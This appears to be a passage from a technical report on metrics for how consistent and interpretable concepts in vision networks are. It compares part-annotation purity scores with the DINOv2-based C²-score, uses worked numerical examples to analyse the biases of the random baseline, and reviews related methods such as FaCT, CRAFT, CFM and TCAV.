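ProtoPNet therefore scores higher than ProtoPool on purity but lower on consistency. One reason may be the pool of images each score uses. ProtoPNet's training pushes each prototype away from other species, so its ten best matches in the purity test probably come mostly from one species, while those of a shared ProtoPool prototype may come from several. In the consistency benchmark, both networks had one-species pools. The reversal fits the bias argument, but it can't be attributed to the pool alone, because the two tests also differ in region size, use of a threshold and possibly the trained networks.

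PIP-Net also shares its prototypes, and it had the highest purity. So a shared set can score highest even when the pool includes images from every class, at least with only ten images per prototype. But ten is so few that a prototype used by 20 species could have all its best matches in one of them.

Class labels also had a large effect on purity. After the first stage of training, which uses no labels, PIP-Net's purity was 0.29 with a ResNet and 0.60 with ConvNeXt. The second stage, which trains on the classes, raised these values to 0.65 and 0.93. It may have made the prototypes correspond better to bird parts. It may also have tied them more closely to particular species, so that each prototype's ten best matches looked more alike. Counting the species among those ten images before and after the second stage would help distinguish these explanations.

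In a further test, Nauta and colleagues dropped the limit of ten and used every patch where a prototype's presence score was above 0.5. On PartImageNet, a set of 158 ImageNet classes with outlined parts, PIP-Net's average purity was 92%. This is better evidence of consistency over many images, but the test was easier in one respect, because a patch only had to overlap the outlined part, not contain its centre.

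Schlinge and colleagues computed consistency over the whole CUB test set. They counted a prototype only in pictures where it was among the five most active, since a user would normally see only those few. This rule also deals with the sparrow prototype that barely responds to a pelican. In this test, as mentioned earlier, PIP-Net scored only slightly higher than the other two networks. The researchers note a marked drop from PIP-Net's published purity.

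| | Consistency (2023) | Purity (2023) | Consistency (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation pool | Test images of one class | Ten best matches from any class | Test images where the prototype is in the top five |
| Region | 72 × 72 pixels around the peak | 32 × 32 pixels | Box around the most relevant pixels |
| Value for each prototype | Pass or fail at 0.8 | Share for the most frequent part | Average over the parts |
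| Higher score | ProtoPool over ProtoPNet | PIP-Net over ProtoPNet, then ProtoPool | PIP-Net slightly ahead |

The larger pool may not explain the whole drop, because several other things also changed. The 2025 comparison gave PIP-Net a 7 by 7 grid, whereas the original ResNet version had a 28 by 28 grid, so the prototypes in the 2025 comparison could not locate small parts as precisely. The box also varies in size. It encloses the 5% of pixels with the highest relevance, so it can cover much of the bird if those pixels are scattered.

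The formula is different too. Instead of the largest hit rate, the 2025 version uses the average of the shares l_i over m parts:

consistency = (1/m) Σ_i l_i

If the shares add up to 1, their average is always 1/m. If m counts only the parts a prototype has hit, a prototype that finds the wing 99 times and the tail once would score 0.5, the same as one that finds each 50 times. If the shares are instead fractions of all pictures, a box that covers the whole bird would score highest. The published definition allows both readings, and neither measures how strongly a prototype concentrates on one part. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the prototypes, even though the pool is an improvement.

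The top-five rule may also bring back some of the old bias. If a ProtoPNet prototype is in the top five mainly for its own species, its pool is mostly that species, whereas a shared prototype must still be consistent across several species. The extent of this bias depends on how selective the trained prototypes are.

Both versions are still in use under the same name. *ProtoMask* (2025) takes its consistency measure from the software library that Schlinge's group published, while *OPAL* uses the one-class version, so their results aren't directly comparable.

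### What part annotations miss

All these scores assume that a good concept corresponds to an annotated part. A prototype that reliably responds to leaves and nothing else still fails the consistency test, because its box rarely contains an annotated part. Nauta and colleagues suggest that some of PIP-Net's prototypes have low purity for this reason. A prototype for "anything bright blue", human skin or tree leaves can make sense to a person without matching any one part.

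ImageNet has a wider range of such cases. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's concepts with the annotations in PartImageNet and found that consistent concepts for grass, a helmet, a floral dress and a ship's mast had no matching label. Other labels were too coarse. The annotations did not separately mark a minivan's windows or a dog's blaze, the pale stripe on its face.

These gaps probably affect shared sets more, because unlabelled patterns such as grass and water recur in many classes. The extra background that ProtoPool's prototypes covered on birds would lower its consistency score even if all its background prototypes were reliable. The gaps also affect class-specific sets. For example, no annotation of a shovel's parts would include dirt, which is one of CRAFT's concepts for the class "shovel".

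Part annotations are also scarce. *OPAL* tests its network on five datasets of similar-looking classes, but only CUB has the labels needed to measure consistency and stability. Schlinge and colleagues lacked these labels for three of their four datasets. Most published comparisons of consistency therefore depend on one dataset of birds, in which all classes share a body plan and 15 labeled parts cover most of the animal. The same rankings may not hold for vehicles or household objects.

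Some networks also use part information in training, which gives them an advantage on these scores. In *OPAL*'s comparison, LucidPPN had the highest consistency, probably because it was trained with automatically generated part masks. This may well make its prototypes easier to understand, but the score can't show whether they are better than reliable prototypes for colours or backgrounds.

For concepts that do correspond to parts, the annotations have a clear advantage over feature similarity because they don't depend on what a second vision network has learned, and the hit rates show which part a prototype finds. A hit rate of 0.97 for the crown is easy to check against the pictures, while a cosine similarity of 0.6 between two regions doesn't show what they have in common.

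## Scoring concepts over the whole dataset against a random concept

To avoid depending on part labels, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues proposed the *C²-score*, which applies to both class-specific and shared concept sets. It measures consistency by comparing the DINOv2 features of the regions that a concept highlights in different images. It then subtracts the consistency of a random concept to correct for similarity between the images themselves.

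### One vector for each picture

DINOv2's patches are too coarse to separate a bicycle helmet from the face beneath it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore use a network called LoftUp to upsample the model's feature map to the resolution of the image, so that every pixel has its own vector.

These enlarged vectors are somewhat similar to each other regardless of what they represent. When the researchers compared a pixel on a broom with pixels in unrelated pictures, they still found a noticeable similarity. They removed it by *centring*, which means subtracting the average vector of the whole dataset from every vector. For example, the invented vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, because the large first entry outweighs the difference in the second. If the dataset average is (10, 0), the centred vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1.

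The next step condenses each picture into a single vector that represents what the concept responded to. For a given concept and picture I, the attribution map is rescaled so that its values a_p are non-negative and add up to 1 over all pixels p. The vector for the picture is the average of the pixel vectors h_p, weighted by the map:

E(I) = Σ_p a_p h_p

If 80% of the attribution falls on a wheel and 20% on the road, the wheel contributes 80% of the weight. The score uses no bounding box or pass threshold, so it falls gradually as attribution moves off the wheel.

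### Weighting the pairs

A concept's consistency is a weighted sum of the cosine similarities between its pictures:

consistency = Σ_(I≠J) s_I s_J cos(E(I), E(J))

The weight s_I is the concept's activation on picture I divided by its total activation over all pictures, so the weights add up to 1. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order.

Suppose a concept has activations of 6, 3 and 1 on three pictures, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two pictures show similar wheels, with a cosine of 0.8. The third shows a round window, with cosines of 0.2 and 0.1 to the others. The consistency is

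2 × (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.1) = 0.318

Nearly all of it comes from the two wheels, because the concept barely responds to the window. The same weighting helps with the sparrow prototype that matches a pelican only weakly. The pelican stays in the pool but has little effect on the result.

The formula limits how high concepts with few pictures can score, because it leaves out the pairing of each picture with itself. The weights of the remaining pairs add up to 1 − Σ s_I² instead of 1, so three identical wheels in the example would score only 0.54. For n pictures with equal activation, the highest possible consistency is 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten pictures and 0.995 for 200 (calculated here). In their talk slides, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe the measure as an average pairwise cosine similarity, but a true average would divide by the total weight, which would raise the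 maximum to 1.

### Which pictures count

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues score each concept on the 5% of its activating test pictures with the highest activation, or on the top ten if 5% is fewer than ten. If a concept activates on fewer than ten pictures, they use all of them, and they drop any concept that activates on fewer than five.

A wheel concept active in 4,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would therefore be scored on 200 of them. A concept active in 150 pictures would be scored on ten, since 5% would be only seven or eight. One active in eight pictures would be scored on all eight, and one active in three would be left out of the results. Scoring "over the whole dataset" means that a concept's pictures can come from any class.

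A class-specific concept from CRAFT has a much smaller pool, because each ImageNet class has only 50 validation pictures. Five percent of 50 is two or three, so the minimum of ten applies. Under the published formula, such a concept could reach a consistency of at most about 0.9 before any baseline is subtracted.

### What a random concept scores

The researchers build the random concept by drawing a random attribution map and a random threshold for each picture. The maps don't depend on what the pictures show, so any consistency they have must come from the pictures and the features.

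Over all of ImageNet, the random concept's consistency was 0.0005, and it varied by less than 0.00001 across three repetitions. When measured within a single class, its consistency averaged 0.4008 over the 1,000 classes, with a standard deviation of 0.1166. If the values are roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of the classes lie between 0.28 and 0.52.

A little algebra explains why the two numbers are so far apart. Let u_I be the picture's vector E(I) rescaled to length 1. The cosine of two pictures is then the product u_I · u_J, and the whole sum can be rewritten as

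consistency = ‖Σ s_I u_I‖² − Σ s_I²

The first term is the squared length of the weighted average vector. If the vectors point in all directions, they cancel and this length is close to zero. Centring moves the average feature to zero, which makes this likely for random maps over the whole dataset. But pictures of school buses mostly contain yellow metal and road, so their vectors share a direction that doesn't cancel, even when the map selects pixels at random.

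The C²-score of a set of K concepts is

C² = (1/K) Σ_k consistency_k − consistency_random

For a class-specific set, the random concept has to face the same restriction as the real ones, so its consistency is the within-class value.

The correction is large enough to change a ranking. In a hypothetical example, a class-specific concept has a consistency of 0.55 and a shared one has 0.37. The subtraction lowers the class-specific concept's score to 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 but leaves the shared concept's at 0.37, so the shared concept now ranks higher. The class-specific concept would have needed a consistency of about 0.77 to match it.

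### FaCT, CRAFT and plain channels

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the score to compare four kinds of concepts from the last block of a ResNet-50. The first two are FaCT's concepts and the plain channels of the same B-cos network, without FaCT's autoencoder. The third comes from CRAFT, which used 600 training pictures per class. The fourth comes from Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which treats the channels of an ordinary network as concepts and traces their activation back to the pixels.

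| | FaCT | B-cos channels | CRAFT | CRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | B-cos ResNet-50 | B-cos ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
| Concepts | Autoencoder units | Channels | 16 per class | Channels |
| Attribution map | Exact pixel contributions | Exact pixel contributions | Enlarged grid of concept amounts | Relevance traced back to pixels |
| Average C²-score given in the text | 0.37 | 0.09 | None | None |

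The increase from 0.09 to 0.37 is the most reliable of these results. Both sets come from the same network and use the same kind of attribution map, and both have a random baseline close to zero, so the correction doesn't explain the difference. The score also rose in a DenseNet, one block before the last, from 0.11 for channels to 0.39 for FaCT. These gains are good evidence that the autoencoder finds more consistent patterns than the channels do, but they aren't evidence about class-specific concepts, because all classes share both the channels and the autoencoder's concepts.

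For CRAFT and CRP, the researchers plot the percentage of concepts in each range of scores and conclude that FaCT's concepts are more consistent. Only the comparison with CRAFT bears on class-specific concepts, and it depends heavily on the correction. The average amount subtracted within a class, 0.40, is larger than FaCT's score. The text doesn't give CRAFT's consistency before the subtraction, so readers can't tell whether the subtraction reversed the ranking, as in the invented example, or whether FaCT already scored higher.

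The networks also differ, since CRAFT and CRP explain a standard ResNet-50 from a public library and FaCT explains a B-cos network. Some of FaCT's lead may therefore come from the B-cos features, although the low score of the B-cos channels suggests that those features are not enough by themselves.

The attribution maps are harder to set aside, because the score averages features under the map. Suppose two pictures contain the same wheel against unrelated backgrounds, and all feature vectors have length 1. If a fraction w of each map falls on the wheel and the rest on the background, the cosine between the two pictures is

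w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

The cosine is 0.99 for a sharp map that puts 90% of its weight on the wheel, and 0.69 for a blurred map of the same concept that puts 60% there (calculated here). CRAFT's enlarged maps are likely to be blurrier than FaCT's pixel-level ones.

On another metric, the choice of attribution method changed how models ranked. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) measured the share of a concept's positive attribution that falls inside the annotated part, for six concept bottleneck models on CUB. With Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, MCBM had the lowest share of the six, 0.260. With a method that multiplies each input value by its gradient, MCBM tied for the highest share, 0.293. *CBM-Bench* applied each attribution method to the same six models, so only the maps changed, whereas the comparison between FaCT and CRAFT changes the concepts, the network and the maps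 together.

Comparing each method together with its network and maps can be justified, since a user of CRAFT sees CRAFT's maps and may be misled by their blur. But such a comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from class-specific extraction. Running CRAFT on the features of the B-cos network, with pixel-level maps for its concepts, would isolate that effect.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also inspected concepts drawn at random from different ranges of the score. A helmet concept and a muzzle concept had high scores even though several classes share them. So a concept can score highly without belonging to only one class, although a few pictures can't show how often the score is wrong.

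### Scores on birds

The researchers repeated the experiment on CUB with a smaller B-cos network, a ResNet-34, and autoencoders with 1,024 or 2,048 concepts. The C²-score rose from 0.24 to 0.37 in the second-to-last block and from 0.32 to 0.58 in the last block. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The bird scores shouldn't be compared with the ImageNet scores. Bird pictures resemble each other more than pictures of buses, brooms and dogs do, and whether this raises the scores depends on which average feature is subtracted. Subtracting the average of the bird pictures would remove most of what all birds have in common, whereas subtracting the ImageNet average would leave it in and raise every concept's score. The published random baselines are for ImageNet only, so we can't tell from them which average was used for the birds. The gains within each block are safer to interpret,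 because the scores being compared use the same pictures and the same baseline.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite accuracies on these birds for the class-specific prototype networks ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, but no C²-scores. They therefore don't re-examine the ranking that Huang's group obtained with part annotations. Scoring ProtoPNet's shared and class-specific rivals by a common standard would be most useful for checking that ranking.

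### What 38 people thought of the concepts

A similarity score is useful only if it agrees with what people can recognise. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate the interpretability of concepts from the DenseNet on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 5. They drew 100 concepts at random from an early layer of FaCT and 100 from a late one, along with 30 plain channels from each layer. Each question showed the ten pictures with the highest activation and their attribution maps. Each FaCT concept also had a second version without the maps. They divided the 460 questions among ten groups, so that about four people rated each version and nobody saw both versions of a concept.

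The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts well above the channels in both layers. The maps also helped, mainly for concepts that people had found unclear from the pictures alone. Among concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or less without maps, those from the early layer gained about half a point with them. Some of that gain may be chance, because a concept chosen for its low rating from four people will often get a higher rating from four others. The largest changes are less likely to be chance. According to the talk slides, a concept for upward curves went from 1.8 to 4.3, and one for backgrounds from 2.0 to 5.0. These examples support the decision to score the highlighted regions instead of whole pictures.

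To test the C²-score, the researchers ranked the late-layer concepts each person had seen, once by that person's ratings and once by the score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was positive for all 38 people, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20.

This is much better than chance. Each person saw about 23 questions on late-layer concepts, and unrelated rankings of 23 items would produce a correlation above 0.4 only about 3% of the time (calculated here). The published description leaves open whether the rankings included the plain channels. If they did, the difference between FaCT and the channels could explain part of the agreement, but not the 20 correlations above 0.7. On average, a person would have seen three channels among the 23 items. If both the score and the person placed those three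 at the bottom and ordered everything else at random, the expected correlation would be about 0.34 (calculated here).

All the concepts in the study came from shared sets, since it did not include CRAFT or any other class-specific method. The same near-zero baseline therefore applied to every concept. Subtracting it left their ranking unchanged, so the correlations would be identical without it. The study supports using DINOv2 features and attribution maps to measure consistency, but it doesn't test whether subtracting 0.40 from a class-specific concept's score ranks it correctly against a shared one.

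Adding CRAFT's concepts to the same questionnaire might not settle this either. Ten pictures of school buses look alike to people as well as to DINOv2, so volunteers might give a class-specific concept a high rating for the same reason that its raw consistency is high. A larger study provides some evidence for this. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on patch features from CLIP and asked online workers to rate the consistency of 908 of its concepts from the five most activating pictures. They mixed in 92 sets of unrelated pictures and excluded workers who rated any of these above 3. Workers rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent, but they rated concepts that activate often slightly lower than rare ones. Wittenmayer and colleagues expected this, because general concepts appear in more varied pictures.

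The same preference may have contributed to the correlations in the earlier study, since a narrow concept would tend to get both a high rating and a high C²-score. A fairer questionnaire would also show CRAFT's floor concept for basketball on pictures of other sports, and ask participants whether it still picks out the floor.

### Later uses and a close relative

Wittenmayer and colleagues, including all four FaCT authors, also used the C²-score on ImageNet. CFM scored 0.465, while two earlier methods, SALF-CBM and PatchSAE, each scored about 0.30. All three methods apply one concept set to pictures of every class, so this comparison doesn't test class-specific sets either.

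Their test of different set sizes is more informative about the score. They trained CFM with about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 concepts.

| Measure | 4,000 concepts | 8,000 concepts | 16,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C²-score on ImageNet | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.418 |
| Consistency with PartImageNet labels | 15.8 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| Consistency with COCO-Stuff labels | 12.5 | 13.1 | 13.6 |

The C²-score fell as the concept set grew, while agreement with human labels stayed level on one dataset and rose slightly on the other. This disagreement may come from how the two measures are calculated. The label-based measure uses the best-matching concept for each label, so extra concepts can only add candidates. The C²-score averages over all concepts, so adding many poor ones lowers it even if the good ones remain. Two sets of very different sizes can therefore differ in C²-score without differing in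 their best concepts.

The results of an independent test are broadly consistent with those of the C²-score. Klotz and colleagues generated pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching autoencoder unit responded to the change. Larger autoencoders could do worse, and moderate sizes offered the best compromise. They also criticise existing evaluations of sparse autoencoders for relying mostly on proxies for meaning instead of measuring whether a unit corresponds to a human-named concept. The criticism applies to the C²-score, although they don't single it out, because similarity between DINOv2 features is such a proxy.

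*CBM-Bench* introduces *semantic coherence*, a measure that closely resembles the C²-score without its last step. Alshami and colleagues also average enlarged DINOv2 features under an attribution map and compare the results by cosine similarity. But they give every pair of pictures the same weight, however weakly the concept responds, and do not subtract a random baseline.

Across six concept bottleneck models trained on labelled concepts, coherence was 46–52% on CUB, 42–45% on PartImageNet and 34–40% on Pascal-Part, a collection of everyday objects with outlined parts. Alshami and colleagues attribute the low values on Pascal-Part to its smaller parts, because a blurred map lowers the score more when parts are small. The drop may also come from the pictures, since CUB contains only birds and even random maps would probably highlight more similar regions there than among the varied objects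 of Pascal-Part. Computing a random concept's coherence on each dataset would show how much of the drop comes from the pictures.

In the same models, a concept can also be consistent but wrong. On CUB, about half of the maximum coherence coincided with Grad-CAM maps that placed at most 40% of their attribution inside the annotated part. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the maps often cover the whole object or a large area around the part. A "wing" concept that highlights the entire bird every time would score well on both coherence and the C²-score, since neither measure checks whether the concept matches its name.

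## What subtracting a random baseline does not correct

Of the two perfect wing detectors, method A has a concept for each bird species and method B has one for all of them. In an example with invented numbers, two wings have an average cosine of 0.85 within a species and 0.60 across species, and a random concept scores 0.40 within a species and 0 over the whole dataset. Raw consistency favours method A, by 0.85 to 0.60. The C²-score subtracts the random baseline and so favours method B, by 0.60 to 0.45, although neither method makes a mistake.

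The calculations below are this report's own reasoning from the formula and baselines that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues published, not results from their paper.

### A lower ceiling for class-specific concepts

A cosine can't exceed 1, so a class-specific concept can score at most about 0.60 once the within-class baseline of 0.40 is gone. A shared concept can score almost 1. One remedy is to divide by the room that the baseline leaves:

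ratio = (consistency − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two annotators, corrects for chance by subtracting the baseline and then dividing by one minus the baseline. The division can change a ranking. Suppose a class-specific concept has a raw consistency of 0.70 and a baseline of 0.40, and a shared concept has a raw consistency of 0.40 and a baseline of 0. Subtraction alone gives 0.30 and 0.40, which ranks the shared concept higher. Dividing as well gives 0.50 and 0.40, which ranks the class-specific concept higher.

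A simple model of the features shows when the ratio is the better choice. Suppose each picture's vector has length 1 and consists of a part m that the whole class has in common, plus a remainder at right angles to m. For a random concept the remainders cancel on average, so the baseline b is the squared length of m. For a real concept, let ρ be the average cosine between the remainders. The average cosine between pictures is then

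b + (1 − b) ρ

Subtracting the baseline b leaves (1 − b)ρ, so a class-specific concept with a baseline of 0.40 scores only 0.60ρ. Dividing the difference by 1 − b recovers ρ.

The model behind the ratio fails if the concept's region lacks the features that images of the class share. A concept for the sky behind school buses may contain little of the yellow metal and road that random maps pick up, and the ratio would then understate its consistency. Dividing by 0.6 also enlarges any measurement error by two thirds. Still, the choice between subtraction and the ratio matters for the comparison with CRAFT. To match FaCT's average score of 0.37, a CRAFT concept needs a raw consistency of about 0.77 under subtraction but only 0.62 under the ratio.

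Even 1 may be too high a ceiling, because no two wings have identical features. *CLASP* (2026) addresses this problem in image generation, where a "concept" is instead an object or style that a model learns to draw from a few reference images. The paper lists each concept's score next to a ceiling, the average similarity among its reference images, measured with DINO features. This ceiling ranged from 0.42 for a painting style to 0.91 for a dog, and its correlation with the model's scores was 0.97, so a low score mostly meant that the reference images were varied.

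For the two wing detectors, the equivalent ceiling would be the similarity between correctly outlined wings, which is 0.85 within a species and 0.60 across species. If these values replace the 1 in the ratio, both methods score 1, as they should. However, measuring these values requires part annotations, which the C²-score was meant to avoid.

### Few pictures, lower scores

The C²-score leaves out self-pairs, so n equally weighted pictures can reach a consistency of at most 1 − 1/n. If the activations differ, the effective number of pictures, 1/Σ s_I², replaces n.

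Suppose two concepts have an average cosine of 0.50 between different pictures. The one with 200 pictures scores 0.498, and the one with ten scores 0.45. If the selection rule applies within each class, all of CRAFT's concepts are like the one with ten pictures, so their highest possible C²-score is about 0.50 rather than 0.60.

The random baseline may also use a different number of pictures from the concept it is subtracted from. If the within-class random concept weighted all 50 pictures equally, its average cosine was 0.4008/0.98, or 0.409. With ten pictures it would have scored only 0.37, so subtracting 0.40 from a ten-picture concept's score removes about 0.03 too much.

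The cap also affects rare concepts in shared sets. A FaCT concept that activates on 200 pictures or fewer is scored on at most ten pictures. This might explain part of the 0.07 drop in CFM's C²-score as its concept set grew, since larger sets often contain rarer concepts. But even if every concept had gone from 200 pictures to ten, the cap would account for only about 0.05 of that 0.07.

None of this applies if FaCT's public code divides the sum by the total weight of the remaining pairs. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the C-Score, which does not have the problem because it is a weighted mean over pairs of different samples and can reach 1 however few pairs there are.

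Subtracting a random baseline does not correct for the pictures that the score leaves out. A wheel concept active in 4,000 pictures is scored on only the top 200, so it could respond to round windows in the other 3,800 without lowering its score. For this reason, *DUNE*, which splits a network's units into subunits that add up exactly to the original, pairs the C-Score with a second test. The test describes each unit by a single concept and measures how well that description predicts the unit's activation over all the pictures, including those where it responds weakly.

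### Credit for choosing pictures of one class

An autoencoder unit could activate on all 50 validation pictures of school buses and on nothing else, yet have attribution maps that are pure noise. Its ten highest-scoring pictures would all show school buses, so its consistency should be roughly that of a random concept within a class, about 0.37 with the cap and 0.40 without it. Because the unit belongs to a shared set, the score subtracts only the dataset-wide baseline of 0.0005.

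A unit with meaningless maps would therefore score about as high as the average FaCT concept in the ResNet-50 (0.37) and far above the plain channels of the same network (0.09). It could score even higher if the ten pictures that activate it most are more alike than ten random pictures of school buses.

The same concept can also get two different scores. Suppose FaCT and CRAFT both find a concept for ping-pong balls, with identical pictures and maps and a raw consistency of 0.75. The concept would score 0.75 in FaCT's shared set and 0.35 in CRAFT's class-specific set, because the correction depends on which kind of set the concept is in, not on which classes it activates for.

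The credit shrinks quickly as a concept spreads over more classes. If random regions from different classes have a cosine of zero on average, the similarity that comes from the choice of pictures alone is about

0.40 × Σ p(l)²

where p(l) is the share of the concept's activation on class l. This gives 0.40 for one class, 0.20 for two equal classes and 0.04 for ten. For an even spread over all 1,000 classes it gives 0.0004, close to the 0.0005 that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured. Related classes would raise these values. FaCT's fox-head concept, for instance, activates for two classes that probably look alike.

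This credit is unlikely to make up most of FaCT's average, because its late layers contain many concepts spread over many classes. Choosing pictures consistently is also useful, since a unit that finds only school buses does pick out one kind of thing. But the attribution maps are supposed to show what the unit responds to within the picture, and the C²-score can be high even when they don't.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) builds small concept bottleneck models by selecting units from a sparse autoencoder, and evaluates them with the C²-score. The selected units scored 0.362 on average over six image datasets. Without the steps that narrow down the candidates, and with random selection in place of the final scoring, the average was still 0.272. Arbitrary units of a trained autoencoder therefore reached about three quarters of the score. Real units chosen at random are a much harder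 baseline to beat than noise, at least on these datasets, which have between 7 and 102 classes. One of the datasets contains only close-ups of skin lesions, which probably resemble each other more than ImageNet's images do.

Stammer and colleagues also used an image-level version of the score, because the four models they compared with AnyBottle give only one activation per image. AnyBottle's concepts were more consistent by this score in 22 of 24 comparisons. The score measures whether a concept selects similar images, so it can't show whether the concept locates a pattern within them. For tasks with many classes, AnyBottle can also start its selection with one class-specific unit per class, which would tend to raise an image-level score.

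### A baseline with the same pictures

A baseline matched to each concept would separate these two abilities. It keeps the concept's pictures and activations and replaces only the maps:

matched baseline = Σ_(I≠J) s_I s_J cos(R(I), R(J))

Here R(I) is the average of the pixel features in picture I under a random map. The matched baseline minus the dataset-wide baseline measures how alike the chosen pictures are. The increase over the matched baseline from using the real maps is the evidence that the concept locates a pattern. The next table shows these two quantities for three invented concepts, treating the dataset-wide baseline as zero.

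| Concept | Raw consistency | From choosing pictures | From locating a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, on many kinds of vehicle | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Wheel, on school buses only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| School bus, with meaningless maps | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the last column is divided by the difference between the maximum possible score and the matched baseline, both wheel concepts score 0.50 and the school-bus unit scores 0. The same rule applies to every concept, so nobody has to decide first whether a set counts as shared or class-specific.

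The random maps should also have the same size and shape as the real ones. If Parchami-Araghi and colleagues draw each pixel's value independently, the map covers the picture evenly and its vector is close to the average of the whole picture. Such averages resemble each other more than single regions do, because the details of each region partly cancel. Suppose every region's vector is the sum of a shared part with squared length 1 and an unrelated part with squared length 6. The cosine between two single regions is then about 1/7, or 0.14, while the cosine between two averages of four regions each is 0.40. The baseline might therefore be too strict for a helmet concept with a small, compact map. Applying each concept's map from one picture to a different picture would avoid this, because the map would keep its size and shape but no longer depend on what the picture shows.

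*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) uses a matched baseline to test whether changing a property, such as the number of objects, shifts a network's features in the same direction for dots, fingers and other kinds of picture. It estimates the chance level from random pairs of the pictures used for that property, so whatever all the counting pictures have in common affects the baseline too. A Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, then checks whether each result exceeds chance. The paper's main figure leaves out results that fail the test.

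### One average for a thousand classes

The formula for the C²-score has a single random term, but the within-class baseline varies widely between classes. Suppose two classes have baselines of 0.52 and 0.28, one standard deviation above and below the average, and a concept in each has a raw consistency of 0.60. Subtracting the average baseline of 0.40 gives both concepts 0.20, while subtracting each class's own baseline gives 0.08 and 0.32.

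These errors cancel in the average over a whole set if every class contributes the same number of concepts. CRAFT extracts 16 concepts per class, so its average would be almost unaffected unless the rule against concepts with fewer than five pictures removes more concepts from some classes than from others.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, however, compare FaCT with CRAFT by plotting the percentage of concepts in each range of scores, where the errors don't cancel. If every class-specific concept were meaningless and scored its class's random value, the scores would still have a standard deviation of 0.117 around zero after subtracting the average baseline. Assuming the class baselines follow a normal distribution, about 22% of these concepts would score above 0.09, the average for the plain B-cos channels. Subtracting each class's own baseline would put them all at zero.

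### What DINOv2 finds similar

DINOv2 supplies the features for both the concept and the random baseline, so subtracting the baseline can't correct for cases where DINOv2 groups pictures differently from a person. For example, a concept for upward curves may respond to a banana, a bird's neck and the handle of a cup. DINOv2 represents parts of objects well, but it could give these three quite different vectors, and the concept would then score low even if it found a curve every time.

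Volunteers in the FaCT study did recognise such a concept from its attribution maps, but it came from an early layer. The correlations between their ratings and the C²-score cover only late-layer concepts, so they don't show whether the score works for simple shapes and colours. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open how well DINOv2 handles different kinds of concepts and whether a better alternative exists.

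The researchers also found that a newer upsampling network, AnyUp, needs centring less than LoftUp does. Scores computed with different upsamplers may therefore differ even for the same concepts.

The *monosemanticity score* also depends on a second network. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) uses it to measure whether an autoencoder unit responds to one kind of thing. The score averages the similarity between whole images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. Because it doesn't use attribution maps, it can't distinguish a unit that responds to wheels on school buses from one that responds to school buses in general. A good helmet detector also scores lower if the helmets appear in very different scenes. However, the published code lets users choose the image encoder, so they can check whether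 a ranking holds when the encoder changes. The same check would be useful for the C²-score.

*DUNE* (Bağcı and colleagues) uses two rankings to compare DINOv2's own units with those from eleven methods of splitting them up. One ranking uses the C-Score, which measures similarity in the model's own features, and the other comes from three vision-language models that looked at the top pictures. The two rankings broadly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.76 (calculated here from the published results), but they differ on some methods. Principal component analysis, a classical way of finding directions in data, came fifth with the vision-language models and tenth by C-Score. Semi-NMF, a relative of the factorisation in CRAFT, came first with the vision-language models and fifth by C-Score. Neither ranking is the true one, but a difference of four or five places is large enough to change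 which method a developer would choose.

### Random pictures, random words and untrained networks

Researchers have used randomness to test concepts in other ways, and each test rules out a different explanation for a good result. Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV in 2018 to measure how much a class depends on a concept that a user defines with examples. For stripes, the user collects striped pictures and random ones. A linear classifier learns to separate the features of the two sets, and the direction that separates them represents the concept. The TCAV score, which ACE uses to rank its concepts, is the share of a class's pictures whose class score rises when their features move slightly in that direction.

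A linear classifier will usually find some direction that separates even two random sets of pictures, and that direction may also raise the score for "zebra". Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training many times, typically 500, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5, the value expected if the direction had no systematic effect. This rules out results that come from a lucky choice of random pictures, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. If most of the striped examples were zebras on grassland, a direction for grass could pass the test.

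The C²-score subtracts the average random result but doesn't use the spread of random results. The dataset-wide random concept barely varied across three repetitions, but random concepts limited to ten pictures each would vary much more. Drawing many of these small random concepts would show which low scores can be distinguished from chance.

Replacing concept names with random words tests whether the names' meaning contributes to accuracy. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, which introduced the LM4CV method, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that on eight datasets, random words classified images about as well as large numbers of attributes written by a language model. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as a warning that large concept pools can inflate accuracy. The result fits the bound described earlier, under which enough random combinations of features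 preserve nearly everything a linear classifier needs. The choice of concepts matters more when there are few of them. Yan and colleagues distinguished the 200 bird species almost as well with 32 selected attributes as with thousands.

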